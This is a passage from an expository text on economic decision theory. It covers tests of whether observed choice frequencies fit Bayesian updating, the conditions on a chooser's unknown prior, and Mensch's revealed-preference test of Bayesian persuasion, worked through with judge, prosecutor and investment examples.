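- Σ_a π(a, ω) = μ(ω) for every state;
- Σ_ω π(a, ω) = ν(a) for every action.

In the test of No Improving Action Switches (NIAS), the analyst observes π. Here π is unknown, but the conditions are linear in it, so a linear programme can check whether a given prior is consistent with the observed frequencies. Doval and colleagues seek to describe all the consistent priors, because the analyst seldom knows the chooser's prior. The analyst must still know the payoffs, because otherwise indifference between the actions could explain any frequencies.

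### Averaging the belief regions

A judge convicts when she thinks guilt is at least as likely as innocence, and she convicts 60% of defendants. Her belief in guilt is between 0.5 and 1 when she convicts, and between 0 and 0.5 when she acquits. Her beliefs must average to her prior, so the prior is at least 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3 and at most 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. Every prior in this range is possible. Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge has a prior of 0.3, the lower end of the range.

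The same reasoning works for any number of states. Let R(a) be the region of beliefs at which action a is optimal. The consistent priors are

Σ_a ν(a) R(a),

which means all the averages we can form by picking one belief from each region and weighting it by the frequency of the action. Any consistent prior has this form, because the revealed posterior of each action lies in its region and these posteriors average to the prior. Conversely, if we pick a belief from each region, we can define an information structure that produces those beliefs with those frequencies.

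This test is much weaker than NIAS. The woman who failed NIAS should choose a only if she believes state 1 has a probability of at least 2/3, and she chose it 40% of the time. An analyst who sees only that frequency can't reject that she chooses optimally, since any prior between 0.27 and 0.8 fits, including her own prior of 0.5. With that prior, she would have to choose a more than 75% of the time to fail this test.

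### The support function

To turn the weighted sum into inequalities, Doval and colleagues use the fact that a closed convex set is fully described by how far it extends in each direction. A direction is a list of numbers p(ω), one for each state, which we can think of as a bet that pays p(ω) in state ω. The bet's expected value at belief μ is p·μ. A set's *support function* gives, for each p, the highest expected value the bet reaches at any belief in the set.

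To make a weighted average of beliefs as favourable to a bet as possible, we pick the most favourable belief in each region separately. The support function of the weighted sum is therefore the weighted sum of the regions' support functions, and a prior μ is consistent if and only if

Σ_a ν(a) max {p·m : m in R(a)} ≥ p·μ for every p.

Information can't change the average value of a bet. If a bet is worth more at the prior than her actions allow it to be worth on average, no information structure explains her choices, and the bet is a certificate. (Volker Strassen proved a more general version of this result in 1965.)

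There are infinitely many bets to check, but each region has finitely many flat faces, and so does their weighted sum. Doval and colleagues' first theorem is that checking one bet for each face of the sum is enough. Each face of the sum is a weighted sum of faces, edges or corners, one from each region, and each is the best part of its region for the same bet. So the list of bets depends on the payoffs and on which actions she took, but not on how often she took them. The frequencies affect only the left side of the inequality.

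The theorem doesn't give the bets explicitly. With three states it is easy to find them, because the regions are polygons inside a triangle. Every edge of a weighted sum of polygons is parallel to an edge of one of the polygons, so the analyst needs only the bets that define the regions' own edges. An edge is a line on which either some state has probability zero or she is indifferent between two actions. These give the two sets of inequalities in the second theorem, which holds for up to three states:

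Σ_a ν(a) min {m(ω) : m in R(a)} ≤ μ(ω) for every state ω,

Σ_a ν(a) max {m·[u(b) − u(c)] : m in R(a)} ≥ μ·[u(b) − u(c)] for every action b and every action c that she took.

Here u(b) − u(c) lists how much better b is than c in each state. The first inequality requires each state to be likely enough at the prior to justify the actions that depend on it. The second uses the fact that her estimates of how much better b is than c must average to her estimate at the prior.

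### Matching one of three states

In Doval and colleagues' example, someone earns 1 if her action matches the state and 0 otherwise, and takes each of three actions a third of the time. An action is optimal when its state is at least as likely as each of the others. Here are the extreme beliefs that each action allows:

| She chose | Lowest probability of state 1 | Largest lead of state 1 over state 2 |
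|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Action 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Action 3 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Average | 1/9 | 1/2 |

The 1/2 in the third row comes from the belief (1/2, 0, 1/2), at which action 3 ties with action 1. By symmetry, the prior probability of every state must be at least 1/9, and no two of these probabilities may differ by more than 1/2. These conditions are also sufficient.

The prior (0.7, 0.15, 0.15) meets the first condition, since 0.15 is more than 1/9. But it fails the second, because the probability of state 1 exceeds that of state 2 by 0.55. She couldn't reasonably have chosen actions 2 and 3 as often as she did when state 1 was so likely. The prior (0.45, 0.45, 0.1) meets the second condition but fails the first, because state 3 is too unlikely for her to choose action 3 a third of the time.

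The prior (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) meets both. For instance, she could be certain of state 1 when she takes action 1, believe (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) when she takes action 2, and believe (0.4, 0.1, 0.5) when she takes action 3.

### Four or more states

Doval and Eilat (2023) stated in *The Core of Bayesian Persuasion*, an earlier version of this work, that the two sets of inequalities were sufficient for any finite number of states. Doval and colleagues found a counterexample with four states. In that case the regions are solids, and a face of their weighted sum can be spanned by two non-parallel edges from different regions. The bet for that face may belong to neither region.

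In their example, action a always pays 0, and action b pays −9, −5, −1 and 5 in the four states. Someone takes each action half the time. Suppose her prior is (0.05, 0.7, 0.05, 0.2), which meets both sets of inequalities. She still could not have chosen b half the time, because her choices of b can't lose money on average. Choosing b in state 4 gains at most 0.2 × 5 = 1. Choosing b whenever the state is 3 loses 0.05, which leaves 0.95 to cover losses in state 2. Each choice of b there loses 5, so she can choose b in state 2 with probability at most 0.95 / 5 = 0.19. In total, she can choose b at most 0.2 + 0.05 + 0.19 = 44% of the time.

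The missing bet pays 5 in states 1 and 2, pays 1 in state 3, and loses 5 in state 4. It is worth 2.8 at her prior but at most 2.5 on average given her actions.

Adding the losing states in order, smallest loss first, gives the exact limit for any choice between two actions. Doval and colleagues' third theorem covers these choices and some with more actions. It requires an ordering of the actions in which each step up changes the payoff by γd(ω) + κ, where d is the same for every step, while κ and the positive number γ may vary. The analyst then needs at most two bets per state, each paying d(ω) or −d(ω) up to some cap. The missing bet in the example pays −d(ω) up to a cap of 5.

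This class includes a version of guessing a number when the penalty is the square of the error. If any guess is allowed, the best one is the number's expected value, so the test is whether the guesses could be expected values under some information. Their fourth theorem covers payoffs for which each step up gains a fixed amount in some states and loses a fixed amount in the others. For these payoffs, the second set of inequalities, two for each step, is sufficient for any number of states. This case approximates guessing when the penalty is proportional to the error.

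The third and fourth theorems use linear-programming duality with a zero objective, as in Fostel and colleagues' proof of Afriat's theorem. The bets are the dual weights on the prior. If the payoffs are concave in the action and higher states favour higher actions, the analyst can ignore every certificate that combines switches to higher actions with switches to lower ones.

### One source of information, several decisions

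Suppose someone decides whether to accept a project that pays 1 if it succeeds and −1 if it fails, and whether to accept a subsidised version that pays 0.5 more in either case. She should accept the original project if she thinks success is at least 50% likely, and the subsidised one if she thinks it is at least 25% likely. She accepts both 40% of the time, only the subsidised one 40% of the time, and neither 20% of the time.

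Taken separately, her 40% acceptance of the first project fits any prior between 0.2 and 0.7, and her 80% acceptance of the second fits any prior between 0.2 and 0.85. But if she used the same information for both decisions, her belief was at least 0.5 when she accepted both projects, between 0.25 and 0.5 when she accepted only the subsidised one, and at most 0.25 when she accepted neither. Her prior must then be at least 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.3 and at most 0.4 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.65. A prior of 0.25 is therefore consistent with each acceptance rate separately, but not with both if she used the same information.

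Dirk Bergemann, Benjamin Brooks and Stephen Morris published the result behind this calculation in 2022. One information structure explains several of her decisions if and only if it explains a single combined decision in which she chooses an action for each and receives the sum of the payoffs. She maximizes the sum by maximizing each payoff, so combining the decisions doesn't change what she should do. The analyst needs to know how often she took each combination of actions. Doval and colleagues use the same result to test whether several people with different payoffs could all have been acting on the same public signal.

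### Clearing a market for beliefs

An analyst may want to know whether a specific information structure could have produced the observed frequencies. Ties make this difficult, because when two actions are equally good at some belief, the chooser may take either, in any proportion. Doval and colleagues treat this as a problem of supply and demand, which David Gale solved in 1957. The information structure supplies a quantity of each belief. Each action's demand is proportional to its frequency and can be met only with beliefs at which that action is optimal. The structure fits the data if the supply can meet every action's demand.

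In the matching problem with equally likely states, suppose the information always rules out one wrong state and leaves the other two equally likely. It supplies the beliefs (1/2, 1/2, 0), (1/2, 0, 1/2) and (0, 1/2, 1/2), a third of the time each. Someone takes the three actions with frequencies 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. One way to clear the market is:

- Action 1 takes all of the first belief and half of the second, which adds up to 1/3 + 1/6 = 0.5.
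- Action 2 takes 0.3 of the third.
- Action 3 takes what is left, 1/6 of the second and 1/30 of the third, which adds up to 0.2.

The allocation also gives an information structure with one signal for each action. Her average belief when she takes action 1 is (1/2, 1/3, 1/6), so the signal for action 1 must arrive 75% of the time in state 1, 50% in state 2 and 25% in state 3.

Gale's theorem gives the exact condition for clearing the market. For every set B of actions, the frequency with which she takes actions in B must be at least the probability that *only* actions in B are optimal. If she had taken action 1 in 70% of cases, the condition would fail for B = {2, 3}, because she would have taken those actions 30% of the time, while the probability that only they are optimal, given the information, is one third.

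### Frequencies pooled over menus

Azrieli and Rehbeck (2025), in *Marginal stochastic choice*, derive the same inequalities for a different kind of missing data. A researcher who studies grocery sales often can't tell which products were on the shelf when each customer bought something, because products go out of stock. She may still know how often each combination of products, or menu, was available, and how often customers bought each product overall. The menus correspond to the sets of tied actions. The overall purchase frequencies are possible if and only if, for every set of products, customers buy from the set at least as often as only products in the set are available.

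Pooling menus removes every testable implication of the random utility model. Suppose the pairs {a, b}, {b, c} and {a, c} are equally common, and 80% of people choose a over b, b over c, and c over a. As we saw, no mixture of rankings produces these frequencies. But when we pool the menus, each option has a share of 1/3, and the same shares arise if half the people rank the options abc and the other half rank them cba.

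The general proof uses a 1971 theorem by Lloyd Shapley about cooperative games. If everyone has the same ranking, each option's share is the frequency of the menus in which it ranks highest. Shapley's theorem implies that single rankings produce every corner of the set that the inequalities define. Every other point in the set is an average of corners, so a mixture of rankings can produce it.

Excluding some rankings makes the theory testable again, under a mild condition on which menus occur. In the example with three pairs, if nobody ranks option a last, everyone chooses it from at least one of the pairs, so its pooled share must be at least 1/3. The analyst's conclusions then depend on his assumptions about tastes.

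### Randomised deviations as certificates

A bet proves that a prior is inconsistent with the data, but it doesn't show what the chooser should have done instead. Rehbeck (2023), in *Revealed Bayesian expected utility with limited data*, shows this with a *deviation rule*, which replaces each action with another one, possibly chosen at random. He proves that the data are consistent with optimal choice if and only if no deviation rule would raise the average payoff under *every* information structure that fits the data. He also uses linear programming to bound an unknown prior.

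In the matching example with the prior (0.7, 0.15, 0.15), always taking action 1 would be right 70% of the time. Someone who takes each action a third of the time can be right at most 1/3 + 0.15 + 0.15 ≈ 63% of the time, whatever she knows, so she would do better by always taking action 1.

With the prior (0.64, 0.12, 0.24), always taking action 1 would be right 64% of the time, but she might have been right as often as 69%. The prior still fails because state 1's lead over state 2, the difference between their probabilities, is 0.52. The certificate needs a coin toss. Whenever she would take action 2, she takes action 1 instead. Whenever she would take action 3, she tosses a coin and switches to action 1 if it lands heads. Her gain from replacing action 2 equals the lead in her beliefs at that point, and her gain from the coin toss is at least the lead minus 1/2. When she takes action 1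 nothing changes, and the lead is at most 1. She takes each action a third of the time and the lead averages 0.52, so her total gain is at least 0.52 − 1/3 × 1 − 1/3 × 1/2 = 0.02.

The bet on state 1 against state 2 exceeded its limit by the same amount, because both certificates come from the same dual problem. The bet consists of the weights on the prior, and the deviation rule consists of the weights on obedience. Doval and colleagues work out the best deviation for each bet in advance, so their conditions contain only the prior, the payoffs and the frequencies.

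De Oliveira and Lamba (2025), in *Rationalizing dynamic choices*, extend deviation rules to decisions made in stages, when the analyst knows neither the prior nor the state. In one example, a chief executive can invest in a project that needs two rounds of funding, each costing 1. The project returns 4 in a good state and nothing in a bad one. Investing once and then pulling back makes sense if the executive got good news before the first round and bad news after it, even though this loses 1 in both states and never investing loses nothing.

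She can't follow the advice "don't invest if you are going to pull back", because she doesn't yet know whether she will. A deviation rule may depend only on what she has planned so far, so a rule that cancels the first investment must also cancel it for firms that would have invested twice. Cancelling gains 1 for each firm that would have pulled back. For each firm that would have invested twice, it loses 2 in the good state and gains 2 in the bad one. The analyst doesn't know the states, so he must assume the worst, a loss of 2. The rule is therefore certain to help if firms that pull back outnumber firms that invest twice by more than two to one. So at most 2/3 of firms can rationally pull back. This limit can be reached if a third of projects are good and firms learn the state after the first round.

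Their general condition has the same form. The observed frequencies ν of action sequences are inconsistent with optimal choice if and only if some deviation rule D has

Σ_a ν(a) min_ω [u(D(a), ω) − u(a, ω)] > 0.

The same method can bound an unknown payoff. Suppose a firm can bet on one of two technologies now, earning 5 if it is right and 3 if it is wrong, or wait and bet later for δ times as much. Choosing by coin toss now earns 4 on average in either state, and waiting earns at most 5δ, so if a firm waits, the analyst can infer that δ is at least 0.8. The analyst can learn more from the proportion of firms that take each action. If δ is 0.9, at most 78% of firms can rationally wait and then bet on the first technology. If more did, the firms that wait would earn more on average by betting immediately and choosing the first technology with probability 0.95. Those that would have bet on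 the first technology would gain at least 0.4, and those that would have bet on the second would lose at most 1.4.

These limits on proportions assume that firms get their information independently. Their sources may differ, since an average of consistent frequencies is also consistent. But if every firm faces the same state and hears the same public news, good at first and then bad, all of them may invest and then pull back. The analyst can then test only whether each observed sequence of actions is possible. De Oliveira and Lamba show that a sequence is impossible exactly when some deviation rule improves on it in every state without making any other sequence worse in any state. By this test, pulling back is possible, but waiting is impossible when δ is below 0.8.

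## Testing whether someone is being persuaded, 2011 to 2026

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's theory of *Bayesian persuasion*, a *sender* chooses what information a *receiver* will get, and the receiver acts on it. In their example, a prosecutor who wants convictions chooses the investigation whose reports a judge sees. The judge knows that only 30% of defendants are guilty, but she convicts 60% of them, which is a sensible response to the reports. If we know the sender's aims, the theory predicts what he will let the receiver learn. An analyst who has only a record of verdicts must work backward, inferring what the judge seems to have known and then testing whether any sender could have wanted her to know it.

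### The prosecutor's best investigation

The prosecutor gets 1 if the judge convicts and 0 if she acquits, whether or not the defendant is guilty. He chooses the investigation before he knows the truth, she knows which one he chose, and he must by law report the result. If he finds out nothing, she keeps her prior of 0.3 and acquits everybody. If he finds out the whole truth, she convicts the guilty 30%. Under the investigation described earlier, she convicts 60%. She knows he designed it to get convictions, but after the report "g" guilt is as likely as innocence, so she has no reason to ignore it.

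To see that he can't do better, we can plot his payoff against p, her posterior probability of guilt. The payoff is 0 when p is below 0.5 and 1 otherwise. The line 2p meets the payoff at p = 0 and p = 0.5 and lies above it everywhere else. Whatever he investigates, her posteriors average to 0.3, so the average height of the line at those posteriors is 2 × 0.3 = 0.6, and his average payoff can't be higher. He gets exactly 0.6 because his investigation leads only to posteriors of 0 and 0.5, where the line and the payoff meet.

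The same method works for any finite number of states. Let φ(p) be the sender's payoff when the receiver acts on the belief p. The most the sender can get is the value at the prior of the lowest concave function that is nowhere below φ, so economists call the method *concavification*. With more than two states, the line becomes a flat surface, or *hyperplane*, whose height at belief p is h·p. A Bayes-plausible distribution of posteriors is optimal for the sender if and only if some hyperplane touches φ at every posterior in the distribution and is nowhere below φ. The test of posterior-separable costs used the same geometry, with the chooser's net value in place of the sender's payoff.

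At p = 0.5 the judge is indifferent, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she then does what the prosecutor prefers. This assumption seldom matters. According to *Perfect Bayesian Persuasion* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2024), the sender can expect the same payoff without it if every action that is optimal at some belief is the only optimal action at some other belief. Here, the prosecutor could aim for a belief of 0.501 instead of 0.5.

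The sender's commitment matters more. He chooses the investigation openly and can't hide or falsify its result. Kamenica and Gentzkow point to the US Supreme Court's ruling in *Brady v. Maryland*, under which prosecutors must disclose evidence that favours the accused, and to the rule that researchers register clinical trials before enrolling patients. A sender with less power to commit can never gain more than he does in their model, but he may gain as much. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) gives conditions under which the same outcome is an equilibrium even if he can't commit at all.

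### Why the corners are enough

The sender can choose among infinitely many distributions of posteriors, so an analyst can't write an inequality for each. A simple argument reduces the distributions to check to a finite list.

The judge is willing to acquit at beliefs from 0 to 0.5 and to convict at beliefs from 0.5 to 1. Suppose a sender, whatever his aims, gets her to convict at the belief 0.8. While she convicts, his expected payoff is an average of his payoffs in the two states, weighted by her belief, so it is linear in that belief. He therefore loses nothing by instead moving her belief to 0.5 with probability 40% and to 1 with probability 60%, since these average to 0.8 and she is willing to convict at both. If he would rather she acquitted at 0.5, he gains, because she is also willing to acquit there.

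In general, the beliefs at which an action is optimal for the receiver form a convex region with finitely many corners. The corners of all the regions are the *outer points* of the menu, and some optimal distribution uses only these points. *Robustness of Persuasion to Receiver Preferences* (2026) proves this by the same splitting argument. The outer points depend on the receiver's payoffs and not the sender's, so an analyst can list them without knowing anything about the sender.

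Lipnowski and Mathevet (2015), in *Disclosure to a Psychological Audience*, developed the method for a well-meaning adviser whose client cares about her beliefs as well as her actions. In one example, a politician suffers a loss for departing from what she said she believed, in proportion to the size of the change. The loss is linear on each side of her original belief, so only that belief and certainty either way need considering, and the politician should learn either everything or nothing. In 2017 they extended the method to senders and receivers with conflicting interests.

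The sender also never needs more posteriors than there are states. *Randomization and Efficiency under Incomplete Information* (2025) restates a result from the 2017 paper that he can choose outer points that are *affinely independent*, which means two different points for two states, and three points that are not on one line for three states. The prior then determines how often he must use each point, so for any menu he has only finitely many candidates to compare. The prosecutor's outer points are 0, 0.5 and 1, and only two pairs have the prior of 0.3 between them. Using 0 and 0.5 gives him 0.6, and using 0 and 1 gives him 0.3.

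### A sender with unknown aims

Mensch first circulated his test in April 2025 and revised it in May 2026. The analyst knows the prior and the receiver's payoffs, and has state-dependent choice data from one or more menus. He doesn't know the sender's payoff s(a, ω) from each action a in each state ω, but assumes it is the same in every menu. He may have no other evidence that a sender exists, or he may be able to watch the sender and want to know whether the sender has any consistent aim.

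The analyst can replace the true signals with the revealed posteriors, one for each action the receiver took, as in the test of No Improving Action Switches (NIAS). This leaves the probability of each action in each state unchanged, and the sender's payoff depends only on these probabilities.

Mensch assumes that the sender informs the receiver only if he does strictly better than by telling her nothing. This excludes little besides a sender who is indifferent to everything. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that, with finitely many actions, if there is any information the sender would want to pass on, he almost always gains strictly from persuasion. Unless the receiver is indifferent between actions at the prior, a small change in her belief doesn't change her action. The sender can therefore sometimes give her the news he wants to pass on, and otherwise give her news that moves her belief slightly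 the other way and leaves her action unchanged.

The assumption means that the sender's payoff from telling her nothing is strictly less than h·μ, the hyperplane's value at the prior μ. The hyperplane has to touch his payoff at every posterior he uses, so in a menu where he informs her, the prior can't be one of them. The analyst knows nothing else about what the sender wants, so every refutation has to come from this assumption.

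### Information that no sender would choose

Mensch's first example has two equally likely states and four actions:

| Action | Pays in state 1 | Pays in state 2 | Optimal when the probability of state 2 is |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 1 | 0 | 0 to 0.2 |
| *b* | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 to 0.6 |
| *c* | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 to 0.8 |
| *d* | −1 | 1 | 0.8 to 1 |

The receiver takes *b* three quarters of the time and *c* the rest of the time. Her revealed posterior probability of state 2 is 0.4 when she takes *b* and 0.8 when she takes *c*. Each action is optimal at its posterior, so her choices satisfy NIAS.

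We can split the belief 0.4 into 0.2, with probability 1/3, and 0.5, with probability 2/3. The average is still 0.4, and *b* is optimal at both beliefs, so she still takes *b* as often in each state. She now holds the prior belief, 0.5, half of the time, and the beliefs 0.2 and 0.8 a quarter of the time each.

So the sender's payoff from what he did is the average of his payoffs from telling her nothing and from giving her information that leads to 0.2 or 0.8. Whatever the sender wants, if telling her nothing is strictly worse than what he did, the other information must be strictly better, and he should have chosen it. In Mensch's illustration, telling her nothing is worth 0.2 to the sender and what he did is worth 0.5, so the information that leads to 0.2 or 0.8 is worth 0.8.

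### The general condition

With several menus, a refutation may have to change beliefs in all of them at once. Let p_ia be the revealed posterior of action a in menu i. We remove amounts x_ia of the observed pairs (a, p_ia) and add amounts y_iap of new pairs (a, p), where p is the new belief at which she takes a. The belief p can be any corner of the region where a is optimal in menu i. It can also be the prior if the sender informed her in that menu and a is optimal at the prior, even if she never took a.

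*No Balanced Prior/Outer Point Signals*, or NBPS, requires that no such change has all three of these properties:

1. Each action keeps its probability in every state, on average across the menus: Σ_i x_ia p_ia = Σ_i Σ_p y_iap p for every action a.
2. Each menu stays Bayes-plausible: Σ_a x_ia p_ia = Σ_a Σ_p y_iap p for every menu i.
3. The change puts positive weight on the prior in some menu where the sender informed her.

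Each belief is a list of probabilities that add up to 1, so the equations also keep the amounts balanced. The x's and y's give the direction of a change but not its size, because we can always make the same change on a smaller scale.

If there is only one menu, the first property implies the second, and each action can be checked separately. The only possible change is to split the belief at which she took an action, moving part of it to the prior and the rest further from the prior along the same line. Mensch's exact condition follows. Data from one menu refute persuasion if and only if she got some information and some action she took meets two requirements. The action must be optimal at the prior, and we must be able to move the belief at which she took it a little further from the prior without leaving the region where that action is optimal.

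The judge would acquit at her prior, so only her acquittals matter for the test. If she acquits only when she is certain of innocence, her belief when she acquits cannot be split further, and the data pass. Now suppose her prior probability of guilt is 0.3 and she convicts 90% of the guilty and 10% of the innocent. Her revealed probability of guilt is 0.27/0.34 ≈ 0.79 when she convicts and 0.03/0.66 ≈ 0.045 when she acquits, so she uses her information well. But we can split 0.045 into 0 and 0.3, with 0.3 about 15% of the time, so no sender would have chosen that information. Acquitting even a few guilty defendants is therefore enough to refute persuasion. Real choices are noisy, and Mensch says that any application will have to allow for some error.

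### Three menus that pass in pairs

In another of Mensch's examples, the data pass in every single menu and fail only when the analyst combines all three. Two states are equally likely. Action *a* pays 2 in state 1 and −1 in state 2, *c* pays the reverse, and *b* always pays 1. If p is the probability of state 2, *a* is better than *b* when p is below 1/3, and *c* is better than *b* when p is above 2/3. The receiver takes each of these actions half the time:

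| Menu | She takes | At the belief |
|---|---|---|
| 1: *a*, *b*, *c* | *a* or *c* | 1/3 or 2/3 |
| 2: *a*, *b* | *a* or *b* | 0 or 1 |
| 3: *b*, *c* | *b* or *c* | 0 or 1 |

In every menu, *b* is the action she would take at the prior. She never takes it in menu 1, and in the other two she takes it only when she is certain of the state, so each menu passes by itself. But the following change is balanced:

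| Menu | Take away | Put in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 of *a* at 1/3, 3 of *c* at 2/3 | 3 of *a* at 0, 3 of *c* at 1 |
| 2 | 3 of *a* at 0, 2 of *b* at 1 | 3 of *a* at 1/3, 2 of *b* at 1/2 |
| 3 | 2 of *b* at 0, 3 of *c* at 1 | 2 of *b* at 1/2, 3 of *c* at 2/3 |

The weight of each menu is the number of pairs we exchange in it, which is 6, 5 and 5 for menus 1, 2 and 3. The exchange preserves the sum of the beliefs in each menu, which is 3 in menu 1, 2 in menu 2 and 3 in menu 3. It also preserves the sum of the beliefs for each action across menus, which is 1 for the six *a*'s, 2 for the four *b*'s and 5 for the six *c*'s. She is willing to take each action at its new beliefs. After the exchange, *b* occurs at the prior four times, in menus where the sender had informed her.

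We can also read the contradiction directly from what each menu implies about the sender. Write s(a, p) for his expected payoff from action a at belief p. If his information was the best he could choose, and strictly better than none, then

- menu 1: 3s(a, 1/3) + 3s(c, 2/3) ≥ 3s(a, 0) + 3s(c, 1);
- menu 2: 3s(a, 0) + 2s(b, 1) > 3s(a, 1/3) + 2s(b, 1/2);
- menu 3: 2s(b, 0) + 3s(c, 1) > 2s(b, 1/2) + 3s(c, 2/3).

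When we add these, the terms for *a* and *c* cancel, leaving 2s(b, 0) + 2s(b, 1) > 4s(b, 1/2). But his payoff from *b* is linear, so the two sides are equal.

The contradiction appears only when all three menus are considered together, as with the cycle of bread, cheese and wine. A sender who gets 0 from *a* and *c* and 6p − 4 from *b* would have chosen exactly this information for menus 1 and 2. The mirror image of these payoffs explains menus 1 and 3, and payoffs of 1 − 3p from *a*, 0 from *b* and 3p − 2 from *c* explain menus 2 and 3.

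### The theorem and its proof

Mensch's main theorem is that state-dependent choice data satisfy NIAS and NBPS if and only if they are consistent with Bayesian persuasion by a sender who informs only when he strictly gains from it.

Suppose first that such a sender exists. The receiver follows the sender's recommendations because doing so is optimal for her, so NIAS holds. To prove NBPS, write s_a·p for the sender's expected payoff from action a at belief p, and let h_i be the hyperplane for menu i. Suppose there were a balanced change.

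1. The hyperplane touches his payoff at every observed posterior, so the pairs we take away are worth Σ x_ia h_i·p_ia to him in total.
2. The beliefs in each menu add up to the same list before and after the change. The total height of the hyperplanes at the new beliefs, Σ y_iap h_i·p, is therefore the same number.
3. No hyperplane is ever below his payoff, and at the prior it is strictly above in any menu where he informed her. Since some of the new weight is on the prior there, the new pairs are worth strictly less than that number.
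4. Each action has the same total probability in every state as before, so the new pairs are worth exactly as much as the old ones. This contradicts step 3.

Mensch puts the argument in terms of signals. If the change is small enough, each menu's distribution of posteriors is still possible. The sender's total payoff is the same as before, but in at least one menu he now sometimes leaves the receiver at the prior, which is worse for him than the best he can do there. He would then have to do better than his best possible payoff in some other menu, which is a contradiction.

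For the other direction, we need to find payoffs for the sender. The conditions for optimality are linear in the unknown payoffs s(a, ω) and hyperplanes h_i(ω):

- s_a·p_ia − h_i·p_ia ≥ 0 for every action a that she took in menu i;
- h_i·p − s_a·p ≥ 0 for every corner p of the region of a in menu i;
- h_i·μ − s_a·μ ≥ 1 for every action a that is optimal at the prior in a menu where he informed her.

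The 1 in the last line replaces a strict inequality, by the usual scaling. In the form Ax ≥ b that we used for Farkas' lemma, the vector x lists the sender's payoffs and then the hyperplanes, and each row of A contains one belief twice, with opposite signs:

| Row | Entry under s(a, ω) | Entry under h_i(ω) | Right side |
|---|---|---|---|
| She took a at p_ia | p_ia(ω) | −p_ia(ω) | 0 |
| p is a corner for a in menu i | −p(ω) | p(ω) | 0 |
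| a is optimal at the prior | −μ(ω) | μ(ω) | 1 |

All other entries are 0. The matrix has a column for each action-state pair and each menu-state pair. The three-menu example has 12 columns and 23 rows. The row for *b* at the prior in menu 2 is the inequality ½h_2(1) + ½h_2(2) − ½s(b, 1) − ½s(b, 2) ≥ 1.

A certificate that this system has no solution would put weights x_ia on the rows for what she took and y_iap on the rows for corners and the prior. The unknown s(a, ω) cancels exactly when Σ_i x_ia p_ia(ω) = Σ_i Σ_p y_iap p(ω), which is the first property in NBPS for state ω. The unknown h_i(ω) cancels exactly when the second property holds for menu i. The weighted right-hand sides sum to the total weight on the prior, which the third property makes positive. A certificate is therefore the same thing as a balanced change. If NBPS excludes every balanced change, Farkas' lemma gives a solution,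 consisting of a complete table of the sender's payoffs and one hyperplane for each menu.

This sender would have done what the data show. Every belief in an action's region is a weighted average of the region's corners. Since the hyperplane is on or above his payoff at the corners, it is on or above his payoff throughout the region. No information can therefore give him more than h_i·μ in menu i. At the observed posteriors the inequalities hold in both directions, so his payoff is on the hyperplane and the observed information gives him exactly h_i·μ. NIAS ensures that the receiver is willing to take the actions she took. In the menus where he informed her, telling her nothing would have given him at most h_i·μ − 1.

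The proof makes no assumption about how the receiver breaks ties. If she is indifferent between the action she took at an observed posterior and another action, the inequalities imply that the sender weakly prefers the one she took.

### Beside Afriat's proof

Mensch models his argument on Afriat's, and the steps match closely:

| | Afriat | Mensch |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown | A utility φ_i and a multiplier λ_i for each day | The sender's payoffs s(a, ω) and a hyperplane h_i for each menu |
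| Assumption against indifference | Some nearby bundle is always better | The sender informs only if he strictly gains |
| Permitted rearrangement | She gets each bundle as often as before, and no day's bill goes up | She takes each action as often as before in every state, and each menu's average belief stays the same |
| Refutation | Some day's bill goes down | The sender leaves her at the prior where he had informed her |

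In both cases the analyst doesn't observe any of the payoff that matters, so the rearrangement has to preserve all of it. A contradiction arises only because one of the rearranged choices is known to be strictly worse, just as a bundle that leaves money unspent is worse for someone who always wants a little more.

The certificates differ, however. When a shopper's purchases fail, a single cycle of purchases always proves it, but a refutation of persuasion may need unequal weights, such as 6, 5 and 5, because it can merge beliefs as well as move them. In the three-menu example, two cases of *b* with certainty of state 1 and two with certainty of state 2 merge into four cases of *b* at the prior. The last step is easier than Afriat's, because a table of payoffs for finitely many actions and states already describes the sender completely, whereas Afriat had to extend his numbers to a utility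 function over all bundles.

### What the choices reveal about the sender

If the data pass the test, many different sender payoffs usually fit them. A sender's choices stay the same if we add the same amount to all his payoffs in one state, because he can't affect how often the state occurs, or if we multiply all his payoffs by a positive number. In the judge example, we can therefore set the sender's payoff from an acquittal to 0 in both states, and write G for his payoff when the judge convicts a guilty defendant and I for his payoff when she convicts an innocent one.

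Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor leads the judge to acquit at belief 0 and convict at belief 0.5. For these verdicts, the hyperplane is the line through 0 at p = 0 and (G + I)/2 at p = 0.5, so its height is p(G + I). It must be at least G at p = 1, so I ≥ 0, and strictly above 0 at the prior, so G + I > 0. These are the only restrictions. They allow the prosecutor, with G = I = 1, but also a sender who cares only about convicting the innocent, with G = 0 and I = 1, and even one who would rather the guilty went free, with G = −0.5 and I = 1. That last sender accepts some convictions of the guilty because otherwise the judge would never convict. The verdicts do rule out a sender who dislikes convicting the innocent.

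If the judge had learned the whole truth, the restrictions would be I ≤ 0 and G > 0. If she had convicted at a belief of 0.8 instead of 0.5 or 1, the data would still pass the test, but only for a sender with I exactly 0. His payoff then lies on the hyperplane throughout the region where she convicts, and he doesn't care where in it her belief lies. Kamenica and Gentzkow treat such coincidences as exceptional. Once they exclude them, a receiver who is persuaded and still thinks every state possible must be indifferent between two actions. An analyst who finds the coincidence implausible can reasonably count a conviction at 0.8 as evidence against persuasion, even though the data pass.

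Mensch shows that the set of sender payoff functions that fit the data is convex, so the average of any two that fit also fits. If the receiver never takes a particular action, the data put only an upper limit on the sender's payoff from it, because any lower payoff would also fit. If no belief would make an action optimal for the receiver, the data do not restrict the sender's payoff from it.

Jakobsen (2024), in *Revealed Persuasion*, shows that an analyst can identify everything in the model from much richer data on the receiver. Mensch notes that when these data are choice frequencies, the analyst needs them for every possible finite menu. If some menus are missing, Jakobsen's conditions are still necessary, but the data might meet all of them and still conflict indirectly, as in the three-menu example. NBPS detects such conflicts in whatever menus the analyst has, but it only partly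 identifies the sender's payoffs.

### Listing the corners

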